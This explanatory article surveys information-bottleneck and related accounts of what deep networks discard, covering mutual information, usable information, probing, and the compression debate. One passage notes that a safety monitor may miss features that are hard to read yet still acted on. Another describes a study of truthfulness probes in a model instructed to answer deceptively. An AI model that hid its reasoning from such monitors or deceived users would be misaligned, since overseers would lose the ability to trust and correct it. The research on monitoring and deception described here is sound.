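# What deep networks discard: the information-bottleneck and renormalization accounts, and what they mean for interpretability

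## What does it mean for a network to throw information away?

A deep neural network uses a series of layers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A photograph of a dog takes up millions of bits and the answer "dog" only a few, so most of the detail must be lost between the two.

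Two theories try to explain which details a network discards. According to the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory, a good network keeps what predicts its target and as little else as possible. The other theory borrows the renormalization group, a procedure from physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. In this theory, a network keeps what still matters at the coarser scale. Both theories need a definition of lost information, and researchers use several.

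### Layers, representations and features

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes. For a given input, they form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as the colour of an object, the topic of a text or the presence of a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more narrowly, for structures in the activations that also influence what the model does. The broader sense includes features that a network represents but never uses.

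Language models mostly have an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Every transformer layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

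new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream equals the vector that entered the network plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer can still remove something from the stream by adding its negative.

### Entropy, mutual information and a one-way rule

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x) is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a property present in one input out of a hundred has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

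Mutual information is the number of bits we learn about one variable by knowing another. For an input X and a representation T, it is I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once we know T. If someone rolls a die and reports only whether the result is even, the report carries 1 bit of the roll's 2.58.

Each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before, so the layers form a chain. The data processing inequality is a theorem about such chains: no step can add information about what stood at the start. If T₁ and T₂ are the representations at an earlier and a later layer, then I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁). Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, drew the same consequence for the target Y that the network has to predict. Information about Y that one layer loses is out of reach for all higher layers:

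I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂)

The theorem allows a layer to lose information but does not require it to. A layer that only rotates its input vector, for example, loses none. In a transformer, the theorem applies to all token positions taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information about the input from one layer to the next, because attention brings in information from other positions.

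### Erased, hard to read, unused

When researchers write that a network has discarded a feature, they may mean any of three things.

- The feature is erased: inputs that differ in it get the same representation, so no decoder could recover it. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can do this. It turns −1 and −3 alike into 0, and the difference is gone unless another part of the layer carries it.
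- The feature is hard to read. The representation still differs, but too slightly or in too tangled a way for a decoder that has to cope with noise, finite precision or limited computing power.
- The feature is unused: a decoder can recover it from the representation, but it has no effect on the output.

A feature can be hard to read and also have no effect on the output. Of these conditions, the data processing inequality makes only erasure permanent.

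The difference between erasing information and making it hard to read matters for mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations to explain, predict and control its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning as one aim. When a monitor finds no trace of a feature, later layers may well still act on it if it was only hard for the monitor to read, but they cannot if it was erased. Even if the monitor does find the feature, the model may not be using it.

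### A worked example

Take two independent fair bits, A and B, each equal to +1 or −1, and a representation that consists of a single number:

h = A + 0.01·B

The four combinations give 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01. All four differ, so someone who reads h exactly learns both bits.

If we now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sign of h still practically always gives the right value of A, because the values for A = +1 and A = −1 lie about twenty standard deviations apart. B is much harder to recover. Even a reader who already knows A and subtracts it is left with a signal of size 0.01 under noise of size 0.1, so the ratio of signal power to noise power is (0.01/0.1)² = 0.01. For a signal this weak, the information in bits is about that ratio divided by 2 ln 2, or 0.007. The best possible guess at B is right 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

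Small changes to the set-up produce the other cases. If the coefficient is zero instead of 0.01, B is erased. If the next layer takes only the sign of h, B is unused, however precisely h encodes it. If the network rounds h to one decimal place, 1.01 and 0.99 both become 1.0, so B is erased for every later layer. The same rounding in a researcher's measuring tool would leave B intact in the network.

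How much information about B survives also depends on when the noise is added. A layer could compute h − sign(h), which is 0.01·B, and multiply the result by 100. If the noise is added after this step, B is as robust as A. If the noise is added before it, the multiplication amplifies the noise along with the signal, and the output still carries at most 0.007 bits about B.

The noiseless case is more common in real networks than one might expect. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested small encoders on black-and-white image patches of three by three pixels, of which there are at most 512. They argue that an encoder with real-valued outputs gives each patch its own output, so the exact mutual information is always complete and provides no information about the encoder. They had to add noise before they could use the measure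 to distinguish encoders. A proof that language models are injective, meaning that different inputs get different representations, also concerns exact arithmetic. It rules out erasure but does not show how much a reader can recover in practice.

### Information that a given decoder can use

Mutual information measures how much a reader with unlimited computing power could learn about one variable from another. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. Their mutual information with the enemy's plans is high because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

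Their alternative starts from a chosen set V of models that the reader may use, for instance all linear classifiers. Usable information is the improvement that the best model in V gains from seeing the representation:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average log loss (the penalty −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer) that any model in the set V can achieve when predicting Y from T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achievable without T. If V contains every possible model, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T) equals the ordinary mutual information between T and Y.

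When V is limited, mutual information can be at its maximum while usable information is zero. Take the bits A and B again, and let the representation be the pair (A, A·B). Multiplying the two numbers returns B exactly, so the mutual information with B is 1 bit. But every weighted sum of the two numbers is uncorrelated with B, so the usable information for a logistic classifier is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information.

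Computation can therefore increase usable information, as decryption does. The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, so Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they present it as a violation of the inequality. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, processing only makes existing information easier to use. This distinction explains how later layers of a deep network can make a label easier to predict while holding no more information about it than the raw pixels did.

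It also means that any claim that information is "hard to read" must specify the decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct a layer's input from its output, then tried wider decoders. When the layer had enough outputs to carry the main variation in its input, the extra width barely improved reconstruction in any of the 21 cases. When the layer was a bottleneck, reconstruction had levelled off in only 44% of 39 cases, so they treat their scores for such layers as lower bounds.

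### Deleting information or moving it aside

A network can also keep a feature in full but represent it so that the next step does not use it. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) distinguishes this readout compression from representational compression, which deletes information irreversibly and corresponds to erasure. In readout compression, the unwanted information moves into the nullspace of a linear readout, the directions to which the readout gives zero weight. For example, if the representation is the pair (A, B) and the readout has the weights (1, 0), the result is A whatever the value of B. Another readout with the weights (0, 1) would recover B, so information in a nullspace need not be hard to read.

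Kalburge and Lengyel based a test, the functional information bottleneck, on this distinction. They trained small networks on tasks with a known ideal solution. One task was to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, each encoded in the activity of 50 simulated neurons. The ideal solution is a posterior, a probability for each possible value of the quantity given the cues, and everything else in the input can be discarded. The usual check is whether a decoder can compute the posterior from the network's hidden layer. Kalburge and Lengyel object that a "copycat" network, which merely relays its input, would also pass this check, because a good decoder can do the whole calculation itself. They therefore also trained decoders to reconstruct the input, which should fail if the network has deleted the information the posterior doesn't need.

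The networks mostly did not discard information about their inputs. They solved the cue tasks well, but their inputs remained about as recoverable as the copycat's. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, did lose some older input when they tracked a moving quantity over 40 time steps with 13 hidden units, but less than the ideal solution would, and the same held with 5 units. The networks also did not consistently move the posterior into a subspace where a linear readout could recover it. In one condition, with a narrow range of cue strengths in training, a cue-combining network did start to compress late in training. By the end it estimated the quantity well but behaved as if its uncertainty were the same on every trial, so the compression had removed part of the posterior that the test was meant to detect.

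These tiny networks on artificial tasks are useful mainly as a counterexample, showing that good performance does not require erasure. The decoders also limit the test. A failed reconstruction could mean that the input is hard to read rather than erased, so the authors gave the decoders plenty of capacity.

### What probes can show

Decoders of this kind are the standard way to look for a feature. A probe is a small model trained to predict a feature from a representation. Researchers freeze the network, record its representations for a set of labelled inputs, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the feature. If the probe is limited, it actually estimates usable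 information.

A probe may score highly for several reasons. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to detect this. The labels in these tasks are random, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is the gap between its score on the real task and its score on the control task. In their experiments, linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while nonlinear probes tended to have low selectivity. A probe may also infer the property being tested from a different one. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe that seems to detect grammatical category may instead detect which word is present and infer the category from that.

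Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer linear probes, so that success reflects the representation rather than the probe, while Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the representation. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Evidence that a network has erased information requires the strongest decoder one can train, while a simple probe is better for measuring how easily a feature can be read. Even a strong probe's failure proves little by itself, and Barez and colleagues count "the probe failed, so the feature is absent" among the misuses of probing.

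A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. Testing whether a network uses a feature requires intervening on the network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a feature, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

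| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before removal (always guessing the commonest answer) | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Fine part of speech | 90% (13%) | 12% | 56% |

Word prediction was 94% accurate before any removal. Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the final layer but made no difference to the prediction, while parts of speech mattered a great deal. The most dramatic figure, for fine part-of-speech information, calls for some caution. That removal took out 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the last column shows that removing as many at random also did heavy damage, so the coarse version is cleaner evidence. The phrase-boundary result covers only the last step of the computation,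 and earlier layers may have used the boundaries already. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance never quite proves that a network doesn't use a feature, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

The same gap appears in a more recent model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the dictionary's entries once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top hundred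 entries in the two rankings had 12 in common. Removing entries that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for entries that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random entries. When the researchers ranked the entries on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so some of the entries that seemed to matter only to the probe did affect the model's answers.

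## What does the information bottleneck say a network should discard?

Every summary loses detail, so a theory of good summaries needs a rule for which losses matter. Engineers traditionally use a distortion function, which assigns a penalty to each way a reconstruction can differ from the original. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) objected that choosing this function amounts to selecting the features by hand. They proposed naming a target variable Y instead, such as the transcript of a speech recording. The statistical relationship between the input X and the target Y then determines which information in X to keep.

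### The objective

Let T be a representation of X. It may be random, so it assigns each input x a probability p(t|x) of receiving the value t. The information bottleneck (IB) is the choice of p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

The information bottleneck objective penalizes the information T keeps about the input, I(X;T), and rewards the information T keeps about the target, I(T;Y). The weight β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth.

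At β = 0 only the penalty for keeping information about X counts, so the best T is a constant. This remains the best choice up to β = 1. By the data processing inequality, T must keep at least one bit about X for each bit it keeps about Y, so the penalty outweighs the gain while β is below 1. As β rises further, finer distinctions between inputs become worth keeping. As β goes to infinity, T keeps everything X can reveal about Y, and the penalty for any surplus detail becomes negligible by comparison.

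Tishby and colleagues showed that the best T satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t)/Z(x,β) · exp(−β·D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction from t departs from the prediction from x. The right-hand side depends on x only through p(y|x), the probabilities x implies for the target. T therefore discards any difference between inputs that leaves those probabilities unchanged.

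For example, suppose Y is either "dog" or "cat". Two photographs that each make "dog" 90% likely are encoded the same way at every β, however different they look. A third photograph makes "dog" only 60% likely. Merging it with the others would lose some information about Y, so T separates it from them only if β is high enough for that loss to outweigh the extra compression. The IB therefore discards useless detail first, but at moderate β it also discards detail that would help a little.

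### The Gaussian case: features enter in steps

The formula for p(t|x) is circular, because p(y|t) depends on p(t|x), so it generally has to be solved by iteration. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) showed in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* that there is an exact solution when X and Y are vectors with a joint Gaussian distribution. The best T then consists of weighted sums of the input's components, each measuring the input along one direction, plus Gaussian noise.

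The directions come from canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method. It finds the direction in X that correlates most strongly with some direction in Y, then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found. If ρ² is the squared correlation for a direction, that direction enters T only when

β > 1/ρ²

Below the threshold its weight is exactly zero, so T erases it.

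The threshold follows from how much each bit recorded about X reveals about Y. In *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025) rescale the input so that it varies equally in all directions. Recording any direction with a given amount of noise then takes the same number of bits about X, so directions differ only in how much they reveal about Y. The first small amount of information recorded along a direction gives ρ² bits about Y per bit about X, which is worthwhile if β·ρ² is more than 1. Further bits along that direction reveal less and less about Y, and a second direction becomes worth recording when the gain per bit from the first has fallen to the second's ρ².

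Take an input with two directions, a strong one with ρ² = 0.8 and a weak one with ρ² = 0.1. Their thresholds are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.1 = 10. Above its threshold, the solution of Chechik and colleagues gives each direction

½ log₂[(β − 1)·ρ²/(1 − ρ²)] bits about X and ½ log₂[(β − 1)/(β·(1 − ρ²))] bits about Y.

| β | Bits kept about the strong direction | Bits kept about the weak direction | Total bits about the target |
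|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 3.12 | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| → ∞ | no limit | no limit | 1.24 |

As β rises from 1.25 to 10, T records the strong direction more and more precisely but does not record the weak one at all. The number of directions jumps at each threshold, but a new direction's weight starts at zero and grows smoothly with β, so just above the threshold the direction is present but hard to read under the noise. Even at full precision, the weak direction would add less than 0.08 bits of information about the target.

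How much a direction varies in the input doesn't affect whether the bottleneck keeps it. If overall brightness accounts for most of the variation between photographs but has no correlation with the label, its ρ² is zero and it never enters the representation. A feature's rarity does matter, because ρ² is an average over all the data.

The directions need not match features that a person would name. In an example from Chechik and colleagues, the input has two independent components, whose correlations with the target are 0.1 and 0.2. The best direction mixes them in the ratio 1 to 2 and has ρ² = 0.05, so T records nothing at β = 15 and starts to record the mixture at β = 20. The perpendicular direction has no correlation with the target, so T does not record it at any β, and a reader of T can never separate the two components completely.

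Chechik and colleagues expected similar jumps in dimension for other distributions. When T consists of discrete clusters, the number of clusters changes instead.

### The claims about deep learning

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the IB as the goal of deep learning, with each layer of a network serving as the summary T. Each layer should keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the layer before it. Moving up through the layers then corresponds to lowering β. They also suggested that the number of layers a network needs is linked to the critical values of β at which the best representation changes its structure.

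They argued that compression is necessary for generalization, meaning good performance on new data. They based this on a bound: the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n training examples is at most on the order of K·|Y|/√n, where K is the number of values T can take and |Y| is the number of labels. They replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T), the effective number of values. Each extra bit that T keeps about the input then doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. But an upper bound shows only that enough compression keeps this error small. A network that keeps more information might still generalize well, so the bound doesn't show that compression is necessary.

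Tishby and Zaslavsky offered only a hypothetical path for the layers of a typical network. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran the experiments in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small fully connected networks on an artificial task with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and a yes-or-no label. The networks used tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. They plotted every layer on the information plane, with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other, and tracked it through training from 50 random starting points.

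Training had two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which lasted up to about 10,000 passes, they lost information about the input, although nothing in the training objective rewarded this.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of information about the input to noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Early on, most batches move the weights in similar directions. Once the training error is small, after about 350 passes in their networks, the differences between batches dominate and the weights move almost at random. They argued that this random movement leads to the most random weights compatible with a low training error, and that such weights keep the least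 information about the input. They did not prove that last step but cited an analysis elsewhere.

They made three further claims:

- Compression is largely responsible for generalization. Their own results complicate this. When they trained on 85% of the patterns, information about the label mostly kept rising during compression. When they trained on 5%, compression removed information about the label too, and they blamed it for most of the overfitting.
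- The trained layers lie very close to the best trade-off the IB allows, with a lower β for deeper layers. They found each layer's β by fitting it to that layer, so the theory did not predict its value.
- Extra layers speed up compression. Random wandering takes exponentially longer for each additional bit it removes, so it is faster to divide the work among several layers. With one hidden layer, a network still had little information about the label after 10,000 passes. With six, the output layer had all of it within 400.

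Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also concluded that interpreting single neurons "can be meaningless", because the final weights are so random that many different networks do equally well. This randomness is a reason to expect different neurons in different training runs, but a neuron can still have a definite role within one trained network. Mutual information is also a poor guide to the roles of single neurons, since it stays the same when a layer's content is reversibly scrambled across its neurons.

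Later experiments challenged the two-phase account. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) recounts that networks using ReLU generalized well without a compression phase.

### When the input determines the label

The theory also has a problem that measurement cannot settle. In many classification tasks, each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the trade-off almost disappears in this case.

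The IB curve gives the highest possible I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). In the Gaussian case the curve bends smoothly, and each β above the first threshold corresponds to a different point on it. When X determines Y, the curve consists of two straight lines. Along the first, every bit T keeps about the input is also a bit about the label, until T has all H(Y) bits. After that, the curve is flat.

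Below β = 1, the best T is therefore still a constant. At every finite β above 1, the best T is a copy of the label and contains nothing else about the input. Features no longer enter T in steps, since the whole label enters at once as β passes 1.

Ordinary training corresponds to infinite β, because the usual loss measures only prediction and has no penalty on I(X;T). Every point on the flat line is then equally good, from a bare copy of the label to a full copy of the input, so the loss alone doesn't push a network to discard anything. If networks do compress, something else must cause it, such as noise in training or layers too narrow to hold all the information in the input.

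Kolchinsky and colleagues also concluded that the IB objective does not favor partial summaries that group similar classes together. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such a summary might merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. But a trivial summary that reports the exact label with some probability, and otherwise reports nothing, always scores just as well.

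It also follows that if a network makes no errors, its last layer has all the information about the label, and so does every layer before it. Deeper layers can keep less information about the input, but they can't lose information about the label in exchange, which is the tradeoff Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-unit layer as T. When they varied β, they found only three kinds of solution. With no price on compression, T kept about 11.5 bits about the image, although the digit itself takes only 3.3. With a price, T kept just the digit, in ten tight clusters. When β fell below about 2.2, T kept nothing. (In theory this switch should come at β = 1, and they put the difference down to practical details of the optimisation.)

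Penalising the square of I(X;T) instead let the network reach intermediate points, where it merged digits into arbitrary groups. One solution had a cluster for 1, a cluster for 7 and a third for the other eight digits, while other runs at the same setting grouped them differently. The digits are about equally common, so any grouping with the same cluster sizes scores about the same. In this setting, the IB can determine how much information a representation loses but not which distinctions it loses.

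A little uncertainty in the labels doesn't solve the problem, because when Y is only slightly random given X, all the solutions still lie near the corner of the curve. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen a related difficulty. Mutual information can't be used to distinguish simple rules from complicated ones when the rules are strictly deterministic, so they made the label in their task random, with the most uncertainty near the boundary between the two classes. But they added so little randomness that the input still provided about 0.99 bits of information about a one-bit label.

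### Who chooses the target?

What the IB discards depends on the choice of target, Y. Tishby and colleagues pointed out that the target for a speech recording could be the words or the speaker's identity. The speaker's accent may be useless for identifying the words but the best clue to who is speaking. In the Gaussian example, a new target could give the weak direction a ρ² of 0.8 and the strong one 0.1, which would reverse the order in which they enter.

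In *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures*, Gökmen, Pan and colleagues (2026) compress bacterial promoters, stretches of DNA that control a gene, into a few binary variables that predict the gene's activity. They note that the same promoter can yield different variables in different environments. For example, a site where a protein represses the gene may dominate when the bacteria grow on glucose but not appear under oxidative stress.

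For an image classifier, the label is an obvious choice of Y. For a language model, the obvious choice is the next token, which the model learns to predict, but this raises two difficulties. Almost every long passage occurs only once in the training data, so within that data the passage determines the next token. The curve then has its corner again, and the best T would be a copy of that token. In the language as a whole, a passage usually has many possible continuations, which avoids the corner, but nobody knows their true probabilities.

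The next token is also too narrow a target. A detail that doesn't help predict the next token may, through attention, help predict one several pages later. A name mentioned once in passing may be worth keeping if Y is the entire rest of the text, and few details are clearly safe to discard if Y is whatever a user might ask about the text.

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) calls the right target for a general-purpose language model an open question, because such a model has to support tasks that nobody has specified in advance. The researchers showed three vision-language models a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes on the residual stream could recover almost everything the researchers tested, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned.

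If Y is the reply, one bit would have been enough and the models compressed very badly. If Y includes any follow-up question about the picture, keeping the rest of the information was correct. The same measurements therefore count for or against the information bottleneck depending on the choice of Y, which the theory does not specify.

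## Do image classifiers and small networks compress their inputs as they learn?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the compression phase again when they trained their small tanh networks on a second artificial rule, but their evidence from larger networks was indirect. On MNIST, they checked only that the weight updates went from mostly steady to mostly random during training. They did not measure the information itself, but argued that this change was enough for compression to occur.

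### Tanh networks and ReLU networks

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more commonly used. In every ReLU layer, the estimate of I(X;T) rose during training and never fell, yet both networks generalized well. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU with a different method of estimating I(X;T). The ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, whose neurons level off at both ends, as tanh neurons do.

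Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that compression comes from the randomness of small training batches. If so, compression should disappear when every update uses the whole training set, but the tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with small batches. The shift from steady to random updates also occurred in networks that never compressed.

They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering might make the final weights as unpredictable as possible from one training run to the next. But compression depends on how uncertain the input remains once we know the activations of one trained network, and maximising the first kind of uncertainty doesn't generally maximise the second.

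Compression also did not go together with generalization. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed strongly and still overfitted somewhat. Linear networks, which have no activation function, did not compress, whether they generalized well or badly.

### What the plots measured

The networks in these experiments are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that I(X;T) cannot fall in such a network if its activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is. When the input has a finite number of possible values, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own activations, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input throughout training. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits. When the input is continuous, I(X;T) is infinite.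 The fall in the plots must therefore come from sorting outputs into 30 bins.

A single neuron can reproduce the effect. Suppose its input x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so x carries 2 bits of information, and its output is tanh(w·x). The weight w usually grows during training. The table shows how many bits of information the output carries about x, first for tanh with 30 bins between −1 and 1, then with 3,000 bins, then without bins. The last two columns show the same for a ReLU neuron, with bins as wide as in the 30-bin case.

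| Weight w | tanh outputs for x = 1 and x = 2 | tanh, 30 bins | tanh, 3,000 bins | tanh, exact | ReLU, binned | ReLU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 and 0.020 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 and 0.762 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.99505 and 0.99999 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With 30 bins, the tanh neuron seems to gain one bit of information about x as w grows and then lose it again. At w = 3, its outputs for 1 and 2 still differ, and the finer bins separate them, but both are close to the ceiling and share the top bin of the 30. The binned output then retains only the sign of x, which looks like perfect compression if the label is the sign of x. The ReLU neuron does erase information, because it turns both −2 and −1 into zero, yet its binned estimate never falls.

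When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller in the original experiment, the curves approached the constant 12 bits. Their proof doesn't cover ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) argues that most networks nevertheless give every example in a data set its own activations, because the examples are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs and most activation functions are strictly increasing over part of their range.

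Some researchers assume a little noise in the activations instead of sorting them into bins. The size of the noise plays the same role as the width of the bins. If we doubled all the activations in a hidden layer and halved the weights applied to them, the network's outputs would stay the same. But the fixed noise would be smaller relative to the activations, so the estimate of I(X;T) would go up.

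Geiger's review covers 20 sets of experiments. Six showed compression, five did not, and nine gave mixed results. He concluded that information planes made with different estimators cannot be compared, even though their axes have the same labels. Some estimates violate the data processing inequality. In a network with layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons, the fourth layer seemed to hold more information about the input than the third because twelve neurons offer more combinations of bins than two.

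### Compression as clustering

A falling estimate still shows that the activations for different inputs have moved closer together relative to the bins or the noise. They may have formed clusters, or the whole set may have shrunk. Geiger calls both geometric compression.

Goldfeld and colleagues studied clustering in networks where I(X;T) can change. They made noise part of the network by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output, both during and after training. An MNIST classifier made about 50 validation errors with or without a small amount of this noise.

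In a noisy version of the original tanh network, I(X;T) rose as the activations spread out and fell as they gathered into clusters, mostly of inputs from the same class. Saturating neurons pushed the activations into opposite corners of the available space, where the noise obscured differences within a class. The same clustering would erase no information about the input in the original network, which had no noise.

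The researchers then added a penalty that kept the weight vectors in each layer roughly perpendicular and of equal length. Most neurons no longer saturated, the clusters did not form, and compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. This network could therefore generalize without clustering, but the difference in accuracy and the task are both too small to show that clustering does harm.

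In larger networks, binning can miss clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, on MNIST. Even with two bins per neuron, nearly all of the 10,000 test images had their own combination of bins in every layer, because a wide layer has so many combinations. The estimate therefore stayed near its maximum throughout training. Yet the distances between activations showed that the last two layers had begun to separate the classes after a single pass through the data.

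### What remains of the original claim

The contrast between tanh and ReLU has exceptions. Geiger describes experiments in which ReLU networks compressed when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Goldfeld and colleagues built a two-neuron example that compressed with leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Gabrié and colleagues found compression in networks that mixed linear and ReLU layers, a result that Spiridonov and colleagues summarise as compression of inputs containing both task-relevant and task-irrelevant information. But the compression did not coincide with better generalization, and Gabrié and colleagues concluded that the two may be unrelated.

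Saxe and colleagues measured information about irrelevant inputs separately. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were pure noise. Total information about the input showed no compression phase, but information about the 70 noise inputs rose and then fell, while information about the 30 useful ones kept rising. The network therefore suppressed irrelevant information while fitting the data, not in a later phase. This result is the closest to the information-bottleneck account, and it also shows that total information is a poor guide to what happens to any particular feature.

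*The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a 2021 finding by Lorenzen and colleagues that compression is most consistent in the output layer. This is almost unavoidable, because as a classifier becomes more confident, its outputs come closer to indicating only the class, and fewer combinations of bins occur. Hidden layers need not change in the same way.

A few experiments avoid the measurement problem because I(X;T) is finite in the networks they use. Geiger describes two, both with neurons that have only two possible outputs. In the first, the layers of a deterministic network lost information about the input while learning the labels, with no separate compression phase. In the second, the neurons fired at random with learned probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the information exactly. That information rose throughout training. Even when they trained the network with a version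 of the IB objective, they saw no phase in which it fell.

Some mathematical results support a link between compression and generalization. Vera and colleagues proved a bound on the generalization error that contains an estimate of I(X;T), for inputs with a finite number of possible values, and Kawaguchi and colleagues published further bounds in 2023. These bounds give a reason to limit information in networks with built-in noise. They are less helpful for ordinary deterministic networks, because I(X;T) can't explain why some weights generalize better than others if it is infinite or the same constant for nearly all weights.

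There is also direct evidence that good classifiers don't need to compress. Geiger cites networks that generalize well even though they are invertible by design, meaning that one can recompute the input exactly from their hidden layers. Of the nine sets of experiments in his review whose authors took a position on whether compression causes generalization, two supported the idea, six opposed it and one was mixed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also became more cautious. In a later version of their paper, in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they only "suspect" that compression helps to avoid overfitting.

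### A new definition of complexity

Westphal and colleagues tried to rescue the compression phase by changing what goes on the horizontal axis of the information plane. In place of I(X;T), their generalized information bottleneck uses

complexity = (1/2N) · Σᵢ [I(Xⁱ;Q) + I(X⁻ⁱ;Q)]

Here the input consists of N features, such as pixels. Xⁱ is one of them and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. Q is a variable built from the network's outputs and the correct labels, with extra weight on combinations that occur more often than chance would predict. If the network makes no errors, Q is the label.

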